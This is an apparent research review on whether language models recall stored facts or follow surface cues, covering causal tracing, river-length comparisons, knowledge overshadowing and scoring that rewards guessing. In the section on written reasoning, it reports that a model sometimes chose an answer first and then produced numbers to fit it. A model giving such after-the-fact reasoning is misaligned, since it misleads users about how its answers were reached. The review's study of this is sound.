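| Heuristic | Invented subjects, with a confident answer and one detected cue | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" | "Canada" |
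| Recall | Widely read subjects, with a confident, correct answer and no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | "Singapore" |

The invented subjects are the most useful part of the method because a model can't have stored a fact about someone who doesn't exist, so a confident answer must have another source. Saynova and colleagues took names from an online generator and removed any that matched a Wikidata entry. GPT-2 XL gave Ukraine as Serok Nuvrome's country of citizenship, apparently because of how the name looks, and "Hell" as the place Olre Hellspirit came from.

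To detect cues, the researchers adapted name filters from Poerner and colleagues and added a filter for template bias based on work by Cao and colleagues. They treated a real fact as probably memorized if the subject's Wikipedia page scored above 1,000 on a measure of average page views in 2019.

They also applied these checks to the 1,209 questions that GPT-2 XL answers correctly in CounterFact, the test set used in the earlier studies. They described 510 of the answers (42%) as likely to rely on heuristics. The template alone suggested the answer in 335 cases, the person's name alone in 155, and both in 20.

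That description overstates the evidence. PRISM counts an answer as heuristic only when there is a cue and the model probably hasn't memorized the fact, and only 172 of the 510 answers meet both conditions. The other 338 concern subjects popular enough to count as memorized, so GPT-2 XL could have either recalled the fact or followed the cue. Another 478 answers, about 40% of the total, concern popular subjects and have no detected cue, so recall is the most likely explanation.

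The name filter is also broad. It flags an answer if the model lists it among the ten most likely countries or cities for the person's name. By the published counts, it flagged 175 of the 205 answers it could check. As with LAMA-UHN, a flag shows only that the model could have guessed the answer from the name.

The template flags have better support. Adding noise to the subject's name should make an answer that depends on the subject less likely, but in 22 cases it made the answer more likely, and the template filter had flagged 18 of them. One of the flagged templates was "[X] is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam". The same check can't identify guesses based on names, since the noise hides both who the person is and what the name looks like.

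### Where recall and heuristics differ inside the model

Saynova and colleagues repeated causal tracing and attention blocking on each scenario separately. The table shows where restoring a vector helped most in GPT-2 XL, and roughly how far the completion's probability fell when they blocked attention to different words.

| Scenario | Where restoring a vector helped most | Fall after blocking the subject | Fall after blocking the other words |
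|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Middle layers, end of the subject | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Heuristic | No single place | None | 20% |
| Guess | Late layers, last word of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers, last word of the prompt | 7% | 50% |

The peak that Meng and colleagues had interpreted as the retrieval of a stored fact appeared clearly only in cases of recall. It was absent for ordinary text, where the next word rarely requires a stored fact, and this supports their interpretation. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 gave similar results.

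Heuristic answers had no clear peak in the causal tracing. The evidence that they form late comes from another test, in which the researchers checked which word each part of the network promoted. For these answers, feed-forward networks in the late layers at the last word often promoted the final answer.

The zero in the table also hides a difference between two heuristics. Blocking the subject made answers based on the template more likely, which makes sense if the name had been competing with the template. It made answers based on a person's name only slightly less likely, although such answers should depend heavily on the name. Information about the name may already have reached other positions before the blocked layers, a kind of leakage that Geva and colleagues warn about in their method.

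When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 recalled answers with 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses, the average again showed the peak at the subject. The heuristic answers and guesses, two thirds of the sample, lacked that clear peak on their own. An average over correct answers can therefore look like evidence of recall even if many of them are guesses, though the researchers do not claim to have shown that this happened in the earlier studies.

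A small neural network trained to identify the scenario from the causal tracing results was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL, compared with 25% by chance. For the two Llama models, it was right 78% and 74% of the time. Of 250 recalled answers from GPT-2 XL, it classified 180 correctly and misclassified 52 as heuristic.

This suggests that a detector for heuristic answers might be possible. But all the recalled answers concern real subjects and all the heuristic ones concern invented subjects, so the network may instead have learned to recognize unfamiliar names. PRISM also leaves out the hardest case, in which a model has stored a fact and the name or template suggests the same answer. Astrid Lindgren's birthplace is probably an example.

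### What page views and filters miss

Page views measure how many people read about a subject, not how often training text states a particular fact about it. Few documents may give a popular singer's place of birth, while many may name the country of a town that few people read about.

The link is weaker still in the newest models. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read. Low page views would therefore be a poor reason to assume that such a model lacks a fact. The gap in storage was much larger in smaller models, so the assumption is more reasonable for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2.

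The filters for surface cues missed 1,771 cases in which GPT-2 XL gave a confident answer about an invented subject. The model associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec, probably because of famous people with those surnames. More than half of the missed cases were questions about which country an invented city is the capital of. The name filter covers only people, so it can't detect when a city's name sounds French or Japanese.

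Similar errors could remain among the answers that PRISM counts as recall. In one of its examples, GPT-2 XL completes "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" with "Japan". Anyone who recognizes Shibuya as a Japanese name could guess that without having heard of the musical style. Requiring high page views reduces such cases but can't remove them all. The recall set for GPT-2 XL is also small, with 1,322 prompts based on only 191 facts.

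Some of the differences between scenarios may also reflect how confident the model was, since recalled answers generally had higher probabilities than the others. When Saynova and colleagues used answers with low probabilities instead of high ones, the last word of the prompt became more important.

The traces also vary between types of model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models. GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model again relied on feed-forward networks at the end of the subject's name. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on it, attention in the early layers mattered more. Researchers would therefore need to find out what recall looks like in each type of model before using these traces to detect it.

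### Which river is longer?

A simpler test, which needs no access to a model's internals, is to ask the model for the lengths of two rivers and then ask which is longer. If the model has stored the lengths and uses them, its choice should agree with the lengths it gave.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, applied this test to ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They used ten numerical attributes:

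- the lengths of rivers
- the heights of mountains and of buildings
- the populations of cities and of countries
- the capacities of stadiums
- the enrolments of universities
- the atomic numbers of chemical elements
- the hotness of chilli peppers
- people's followers on social media

Each pair of items appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, and each wording was tried with the items in both orders. The researchers asked the model for the numbers separately, in three wordings, and kept the answer in which it was most confident.

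For every model, ranking the pairs by the numbers it gave was correct more often than its direct choices were. The smallest models chose barely better than chance, even though using their own numbers would have improved their choices. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which favoured the numbers because the researchers kept the one closest to the truth when a reply contained several.

Qwen3-32B gave contradictory answers about the lengths of two rivers. When asked for the lengths directly, it gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka, which makes the Krka shorter. When asked which was shorter, and allowed to reason in writing first, it chose the Breg. That choice was correct, because the true lengths are 49 km and 73 km, whereas the lengths it had stated would have led to the wrong answer. A contradiction like this shows that the model didn't use the numbers it gives when asked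 directly, though those numbers may still be wrong.

### Measuring the pull of each cue

Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface cues that could explain such choices. The model may favour the item mentioned first, the more popular item, or the item more closely associated with words such as "longest". They measured this association using word vectors, which reflect the contexts in which words appear, and compared each item's vector with those of five adjectives for large values and five for small ones. By this measure, the Mystic River (113 km) seems longer than the Bega River (256 km).

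These cues often point to the right answer. The more popular river was the longer one in 61% of pairs, so a model that preferred famous rivers would look as if it had stored some lengths. But among chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as carbon and oxygen are the best known.

To separate the influences, the researchers sorted the questions into 16 groups according to whether each of the three cues, and the model's own numbers, favoured the correct answer. They kept the same number of questions from each group, so that the cues were right equally often and were uncorrelated with one another. For rivers and Qwen3-32B, this left 3,872 of 18,322 comparisons.

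They then calculated a risk ratio for each influence by dividing the model's accuracy when the influence favours the correct answer by its accuracy when it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the influence has no effect. If a model is right 66% of the time when the correct river is the more popular one and 60% of the time otherwise, the risk ratio for popularity is 1.1.

| Influence | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
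| Order of the items | Largest of the three cues in every model, almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with "large" words | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Up to about 1.5 in the largest models |

The strongest cue was the order of the names, which has nothing to do with the rivers themselves. In most of the small and medium models, this order affected accuracy more than whether the model's own numbers were right.

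The weak result for association doesn't contradict the larger effects that Elazar and colleagues found for co-occurrence in BERT. They measured how often a subject appears with a possible answer. Here the question already contains both possible answers, and the cue is each river's association with an adjective, which is estimated from word vectors, not from counts in the models' training text.

The balancing also doesn't account for how easy each pair is. If one river is ten times as long as the other, even rough numbers will rank them correctly, and the model will probably choose correctly too, whatever process it uses. Some of the apparent influence of the model's numbers on its choices may therefore come from easy pairs.

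### How size changes the balance

Lehmann and colleagues tested how well cues could explain each model's choices by fitting a simple statistical formula that used only popularity, association and the model's preference for the first or second position. On average, the formula predicted between 59% and 70% of a model's choices. It was more accurate than predictions based on the model's own numbers for the smallest models, but less accurate for the larger ones.

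The researchers then compared questions where the model's choice agreed with its numbers but not with the cues to questions where it agreed with the cues but not with the numbers. Larger models' choices tended to match their numbers when the two stated values were far apart. The average gap between the values differed between the two groups of questions by about 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d) in models with 1 billion parameters and 0.79 in those with 32 billion. Larger models' choices also matched their numbers more often when those numbers were accurate and changed little between wordings.

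They conclude that larger models "strategically choose" between knowledge and heuristics, and describe this as a form of metacognition, or awareness of one's own knowledge. A simpler process could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model forms a rough estimate of each river's length, and a cue shifts the comparison slightly towards one river. If the estimates are far apart, the shift doesn't affect the answer, but if they are close, it can change it. The model would then appear to use its estimates only when they were reliable, even though it never assessed their reliability.

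The researchers also argue that larger models do better because they use their knowledge more, not because they have more of it. Their main evidence is that rankings based on the numbers Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave were more accurate than those of some much larger models, yet the two models did worse when asked to choose directly. But Llama3-8B failed to give a usable number for 11.4% of the questions on average, and for almost half of them on one attribute. The analysis left these questions out, which may have made the model's numerical knowledge look better. Across all ten models, the larger ones tended to give slightly more accurate numbers, so better knowledge probably explains some of the improvement.

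### What written reasoning changes

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. When Lehmann and colleagues allowed the three Qwen3 models up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on comparisons rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the comparisons' agreement with the models' own numbers rose by almost as much. The effects of all three cues became negligible in the two larger models, but the order of the items still had a strong effect in Qwen3-1.7B.

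Agreement remained well below 100%, which is surprising if the reasoning is just looking up and comparing two numbers. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found several other patterns. Sometimes a model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to fit it. At other times it skipped the reasoning or relied on a heuristic argument.

In its reasoning about the Breg, Qwen3-32B placed the river in Croatia (it is in Germany), suggested lengths of about 30 km for the Breg and 70 km for the Krka, and then raised the possibility that it had swapped them. It also reasoned that being the longer river would explain the Krka's fame and waterfalls. The correct answer could have come from the suggested lengths, the association between fame and size, or both.

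One explanation in the paper is that reasoning mostly changes whether a model follows its numbers, not the numbers themselves. The researchers measured the numbers only without reasoning, so they couldn't test this. In all three reasoning examples they published, the model's direct answers had ranked the pair wrongly, but with reasoning it produced new numbers that ranked the pair correctly. Three examples are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that reasoning can also improve recall.

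Calderon and colleagues found stronger evidence of this in more capable models. In models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it did not seem to have stored. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-read pages and 11.3 points for the most-read.

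These questions don't need several logical steps, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identify two causes. The additional tokens let the model do more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. The second cause resembles association, since the related facts work as cues, but here the cues help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

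*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concludes that the models do not do their best reasoning by default when a question asks for a fact.

### Shallow matching or selective use of facts

These results could mean that models mostly match surface cues and that their stored facts have little influence on many answers. They could also mean that models store facts and use them, but not always.

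Research on how models compare numbers supports the view that they rely on shallow heuristics, even when the prompt supplies the numbers. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They tested whether the models' preferences fitted the direct method of converting both lengths to the same unit, or a combination of two separate cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger.

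When Qwen3-4B compared metric lengths that were nearly equal, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit. Changing the model's internal representation of the cues also shifted its answers more effectively than changing the representations proposed by other explanations. A model may therefore store the correct lengths of two rivers and still compare them badly.

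*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) supports the other reading, that stored numbers can influence a choice directly. It reports that a simple formula could estimate attributes such as a person's year of birth from a model's internal vectors. Altering the relevant part of a vector changed the model's comparisons more than a random change did. However, this analysis excluded comparisons the model had got wrong, where cues are most likely to have overridden the stored numbers.

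The evidence favours shallow matching for the smallest models Lehmann and colleagues tested, whose choices depended more on cues than on their own numbers. It favours selective use for larger models, because their choices follow their numbers more closely and reasoning helps them recover stored facts that they could not recall directly.

The two readings may also describe a single process in which stored facts and surface cues both raise the scores of possible answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. To test this, researchers could apply causal tracing to questions where a model has stored the fact but a cue favours a different answer, such as the native language of a French actor with an Italian name. When the model gives the answer favoured by the cue, the trace of recall should still appear at the subject if the two influences add up, but should be weak or absent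 if the model switches between separate strategies.

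## Why the wrong answer is still on topic

The experiments on names, wording and co-occurrence suggest an argument for why a model that fails to recall Canada's capital usually names another city, often a Canadian one:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting probable words, whether or not they are true.
2. Many sentences share a topic or call for the same type of answer, so a model learns these patterns quickly. Each fact is arbitrary, so the model learns it slowly.
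3. When a fact is weak or missing, the cues for topic and type remain.
4. The model then gives the word of the right type that it associates most strongly with the subject.

### A worked example

A model gives every word a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(word) = e^(score of the word) / Σ e^(score),

where the sum runs over all the words. Each extra point makes a word about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

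Suppose only four words could complete "The capital of Canada is", and each gets some points for being the right type of answer and some for its association with Canada. The scores below are invented.

| Completion | Type | Association | Total | Probability | Total with stored fact | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11% | 9 | 88% |
| Toronto | 3 | 4 | 7 | 84% | 7 | 12% |
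| Paris | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4% | 4 | 0.6% |
| banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0 | under 0.1% |

Without the stored fact, Toronto easily scores highest overall because it scores well for both type and association with Canada. Paris has the highest score for type because texts mention it so often as a capital, and it would come first if "Canada" had no effect. If "capital" had no effect, a word such as "hockey" might come first.

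The stored fact adds 4 points to Ottawa, which is enough to reverse the result. If it added only 1 point, Toronto would still have a probability of about 70%. A model could therefore store the fact and still give the wrong answer.

### Do models add up scores like this?

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a similar process in the language model Pythia-2.8b. A word's final score is roughly the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward networks, so they could measure each contribution. They also split each head's contribution by the prompt words it came from. Their 106 prompts covered ten relations and included "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

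They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads promote words related to the subject, whatever the question. One such head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads promote many answers of the type that the relation calls for, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward networks at the last word of the prompt promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

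Excluding several parts that lowered the score, subject heads supplied 18% of the final score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward networks 30%. "Italy" scored highest because it is both related to the Colosseum and a country. Albania, a country with no special connection to the Colosseum, came second, and Rome, which is connected to it but is not a country, came third. For the Eiffel Tower, the top three answers were France, Belgium and Paris.

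The cue for type can also be quite broad. When the prompt was about England's capital, the most important relation head promoted London, but also Mumbai, Philadelphia and Chicago. It seems to promote cities in general, which would help Toronto as much as Ottawa.

Unlike the worked example, this account has no separate score for a stored fact. Subject heads read a vector in which earlier layers have already gathered information about the subject. One of these heads extracts several kinds of information about countries, including their cities and currencies. Association and recall may therefore produce the answer through the same mechanism, so the example simplifies by separating them.

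Chughtai and colleagues studied only prompts for which the correct answer ranked in the top ten, usually first, so the idea that wrong answers arise in the same way is an inference. The division between heads was also less clear in a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. A relation head often favoured the correct sport for a particular player, because information about the player had already moved to the words that state the relation. When the researchers blocked that movement, the head stopped doing so.

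### Probable words and true words

Training does not reward truth directly, but a model that predicts factual text better usually gets more facts right. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how closely the two abilities are linked. They took sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and expert answers, and used a language model to write three false versions of each. For example, one false version changes the year a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987. A model passes if it gives the true sentence a higher average log-probability per token than any false version.

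They tested 17 models with between 110 million and 66 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but the best score on the Wikipedia sentences was 58%, compared with 25% for guessing. Models that predicted Wikipedia text well also tended to score well, with some exceptions. OPT-66B predicted the text less well than the much smaller GPT-J, yet it chose the true sentence more often. When people checked text written by both models, the test score was a better guide to which model was more factual than how well each predicted Wikipedia text.

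Better prediction usually makes a model's statements more accurate, but a fact often depends on only one or two words in a sentence. A model can predict the other words well and still get a key word wrong, such as the year of an event.

### Topic, type and facts during training

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how quickly models learn topic, style and facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They then asked ChatGPT to rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing one feature at a time. An abstract about a rare cancer became one about financial fraud, a casual version of the original, or a version with false details. They calculated a model's preference for the original as

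preference = average log P(original) − average log P(rewritten version).

The preference for biomedical topics and academic style was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, and the models acquired it there from only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. The preference for true details grew slowly and was spread more evenly through the text. Zhang and Wu also repeated the training while updating less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. The model learned topic and style about as well as before but learned far fewer facts from the larger sets of abstracts.

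As Zhang and Wu acknowledge, the comparison favours topic and style because the models had probably seen plenty of medical and academic writing in their original training. The fine-tuning may only have strengthened a preference for something familiar, whereas many of the facts were new. The topic of an abstract is also much broader than the type of an answer, so learning to write about medicine does not teach a model that a question asking for a capital should be answered with a city.

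In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues avoided both problems by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. A model that knows nothing about individuals does best by predicting each value according to how common it is. If 5% of the people were born in Shanghai, it should give Shanghai a probability of 0.05 for everyone. The researchers used this as a baseline and tested the models on sentences with new wording, so that memorizing whole sentences would not help.

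Learning had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each value was and reached the baseline.
2. It stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. It then gradually learned which values belonged to which person.

In the first phase, the model paid little attention to people's names when it predicted an attribute. Attention to the names grew during the second phase, even though the model's answers did not improve. To test whether the time taken to develop this attention caused the delay, the researchers trained another model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the second phase, and the delay disappeared. The same three phases appeared with different model sizes, learning rates and numbers of people.

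In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a simplified model also learns in stages. Their task hides a subject and a relation among meaningless tokens, and the model must predict the object. At one stage, which they call the "hallucination" stage, the output depends only on the relation, so a question about a capital would get the same answer probabilities whatever the country. The model has a single attention head and uses a simpler calculation than a normal transformer.

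These results support the claim that models learn types of answer before individual facts, but they don't show that models learn associations before facts. The invented biographies contain no wrong answer that often appears with the subject, as Toronto does with Canada. The link between Canada and Toronto is as specific to Canada as the fact about its capital. If a model learns the link sooner, that is probably because texts mention Canada and Toronto together more often.

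Unlike the biographies, real text also mentions some people far more often than others. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people more common, the second phase became shorter, but the model took longer to learn about the rarest people. So a large model may soon stop guessing from type alone about famous subjects but keep guessing that way about obscure ones.

### What remains when the fact is weak or missing

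Calderon and colleagues found that in the strongest models, facts are more often hard to recall than missing. The third premise can still apply to these models if "weak" includes stored facts that add too little to the right answer's score. The premise then no longer depends on how slowly the model learned the fact.

A model that lacks a fact doesn't always just fall back on the remaining cues. Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on people who had not appeared in training. With no information about these people, a model should give each birthplace a probability that matches how common it is. Instead, the models gave wrong values with more confidence than they should have had, though with less than they had about people they had seen. This overconfidence began as soon as the models started learning facts about individuals.

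The models may have treated a new name as if it were partly a familiar one. Whatever the reason, their answers depended on more than how common each value was. In the worked example, a model without the fact about Ottawa might similarly add several points to an arbitrary city, so its answer might not be Toronto.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) gives more recent evidence that large models' errors tend to stay on topic. It distinguishes responses that fail to recognize the person or thing asked about from responses that recognize it but get details wrong. The rate of the first kind was 54.75% among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 11.91% among larger commercial models. The rate of wrong details was only about 25% lower in the larger models. Larger models therefore seem much better at identifying the subject than at getting every detail right.

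### The strongest associate of the right type

Cheng and colleagues placed irrelevant statements before questions, and their results include clear examples of a model combining a type with an association. When asked which continent Alpha Island belongs to, the model answered "Alpha" without a preceding statement, "Asia" after a statement about Buddhism in the Indo-Greek Kingdom, and "Europe" after one about Switzerland. The question called for a continent, and the statement affected which one the model chose.

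To test this more widely, the researchers took several types of answer and, for each type, paired each of 100 statements with 100 questions that called for it. The PMI between a statement and its associated answer averaged about 4. If they used base 2 logarithms, the answer was roughly 16 times as common with that statement as in general. But these associations came from text the researchers had added. When a model lacks a fact, the association has to come from the subject itself, which these experiments do not test.

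The co-occurrence studies come closer to that case, but they support the fourth premise only in part. Elazar and colleagues found a clear effect of co-occurrence on BERT's answers, but in most of GPT-J's errors in Kang and Choi's study, the wrong answer did not have a higher co-occurrence count than the correct one. A model's associations may also depend on things other than raw counts, such as how close together two words appear. A proper test has to measure the association separately and then use it to predict the error, because if we call whatever the model answers its "strongest associate", the premise can never be wrong.

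An answer of the wrong type can still rank highly if it is strongly enough associated with the subject. When a prompt about the Eiffel Tower called for a country, Pythia ranked Paris above almost every country.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Besides filling a gap, a false answer can result from what researchers call "knowledge overshadowing", in which a common fact displaces a rarer one with similar wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists. The model's answer included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, so it matched "AI scientists" but ignored "female".

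To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one condition was 10 to 100 times as common as another. A negation task, for example, contained many questions about who is a renowned physicist and few about who is not. They measured the relative hallucination rate

R = HR / RR,

where HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, and RR is how often it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. If a model gives the common answer to 45% of the rare questions and 90% of the common ones, R is 50%.

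On questions about where events happened, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 51.2% when one type of event was ten times as common as another to 74.4% when it was 100 times as common. On the negation task, the rate rose from 72.7% to 83.0%. The researchers also trained models on random token sequences, where earlier knowledge could not help.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
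| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

The effect of imbalance is clear for every model. The researchers also conclude that larger models do worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among the Pythia models, the average rate rises by less than five points as size increases more than 17-fold, and at an imbalance of 100 to 1 the largest Pythia does better than the smallest. Llama 2 has a higher rate, but it also differs from Pythia in design and training.

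### A law for overshadowing

In a second study, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch and fitted a formula to the results. They varied one of three quantities at a time:

- P, how many times as common the popular fact is
- L, the length of the rare prompt divided by the length of the part that sets it apart
- S, the number of parameters in the model

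The researchers report that a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Only the word "singer" separates this prompt from one about a famous politician.

For popularity, the fitted law is

R = α log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants. The laws for L and S have the same form. Doubling P always adds the same amount to R, so going from 10:1 to 20:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The researchers then used the fitted lines to predict how often models fine-tuned on ordinary language would make such errors. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average, or about 4 points for a rate of 50%.

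That is a good result for a simple formula, but it applies to a narrow situation in which the researchers chose how often each fact appeared. They acknowledge that they can't measure this precisely in real training text. The law also can't hold for very large imbalances, because a logarithm keeps rising while a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time, a limit Llama 2 had already reached on the random sequences.

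The predicted effect of size is harder to reconcile with other research. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models do better on rare facts. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge in several fields, likewise reports that larger open models are more accurate, although they do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The studies may measure different things, since most rare facts have a distinctive subject, while the overshadowing experiments use pairs of almost identical prompts.

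A lack of storage space does not fully explain the wrong answers either. Nichani and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer can answer every question in their task if its parameter count grows nearly in proportion to the number of facts. Their proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on very uneven data will find them.

The examples from more capable models are suggestive, but they are a few selected cases and don't show how common on-topic false completions are. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive. When a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the famous version where the cat starts out alive. DeepSeek-V3 gave an on-topic but false answer when asked who wrote a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title. It named Kaplan, an author of a better-known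 paper on scaling laws.

Overshadowing could explain the answer "Toronto" if training text contained many sentences about Canada's largest city and few similar ones about its capital. The word "capital" would then have too little influence on the answer. Overshadowing, unlike a missing fact, can cause this error even when the training text states the right answer clearly and contains no false statements. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on model errors also applies to error-free training text.

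### Errors with other causes

Some false answers look the same but occur because a model can repeat a falsehood that is common in its training text, not because a fact is missing or overshadowed. Lin, Hilton and Evans created TruthfulQA in 2021 to test for such errors, with questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception. If enough texts stated that Toronto was Canada's capital, a model could store that claim as it would a fact. In the worked example, the 4 extra points would go to Toronto. The answer would depend on both the subject and the relation, so tests that change one or the other could not distinguish it from recall of a true fact.

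Outdated answers are similar, except that they were once true. Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, before its name changed back to Astana. A model trained on text from 2020 could correctly recall "Nur-Sultan" from that text and be wrong today. Training on newer text would fix this error, but reducing the model's reliance on surface cues would not.

A third cause is the way software chooses words. A program may always take the most probable word, or it may sample, choosing at random according to the probabilities. In the worked example, Toronto has a probability of 12% even with the stored fact, so sampling would produce it about once in eight attempts.

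A setting called temperature divides all the scores by a fixed number before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the differences between scores double. Toronto's probability then falls from 12% to about 2% if the model has stored the fact, but rises from 84% to about 98% if it hasn't. A lower temperature therefore prevents many sampling errors but makes errors due to a missing fact more consistent. Repeating a question can help tell these errors apart, because a sampling error should usually disappear.

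Measuring how much sampling contributes in practice is difficult. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compares the probability that a model gives each word with the probability from a stronger model:

δ = log P(model) − log P(stronger model).

A positive δ means that the model assigns the word a higher probability than the stronger model does. The average of δ² is the square of the average δ plus the variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls "decoding risk". The variance's share of the total rose from 31% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in one with 14 billion. Reducing the variance while holding the average δ fixed removed 35% to 74% of the hallucinations that a web search had confirmed.

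This suggests that word choice during writing causes many errors that better knowledge alone would not fix. But decoding risk is broader than bad luck in sampling, because it also includes cases where the model assigns a high probability to a word that the stronger model assigns a low one. The study also covers errors that build up over a long response, where one false word can lead to another, which cannot happen in a one-word answer about Canada's capital.

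## Confidence and declining to answer

In the worked example about Canada's capital, a model that lacked the fact gave "Toronto" a probability of 84%. It could have replied "I don't know" instead. Whether a model gives that reply depends partly on how developers score it and partly on whether anything inside it distinguishes a guess from a recalled fact.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A student with only a 10% chance of being right should still guess. Of ten widely used tests of language models, nine scored answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select for guessing.

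The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. Answering with 60% confidence then loses 0.6 points on average, while answering with 90% confidence gains 0.6.

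In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the study, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed how ordinary scoring can discourage a useful method. They gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, then had each model answer every question twice and decline if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

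| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in the fourth, but all four scored worse with it on accuracy alone. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the check raised every model's score. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

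### Facts that appear only once

Scoring affects the later stages of training, but a model already makes errors after the first stage. Kalai and colleagues' proof, which uses the model to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones, gives this minimum:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

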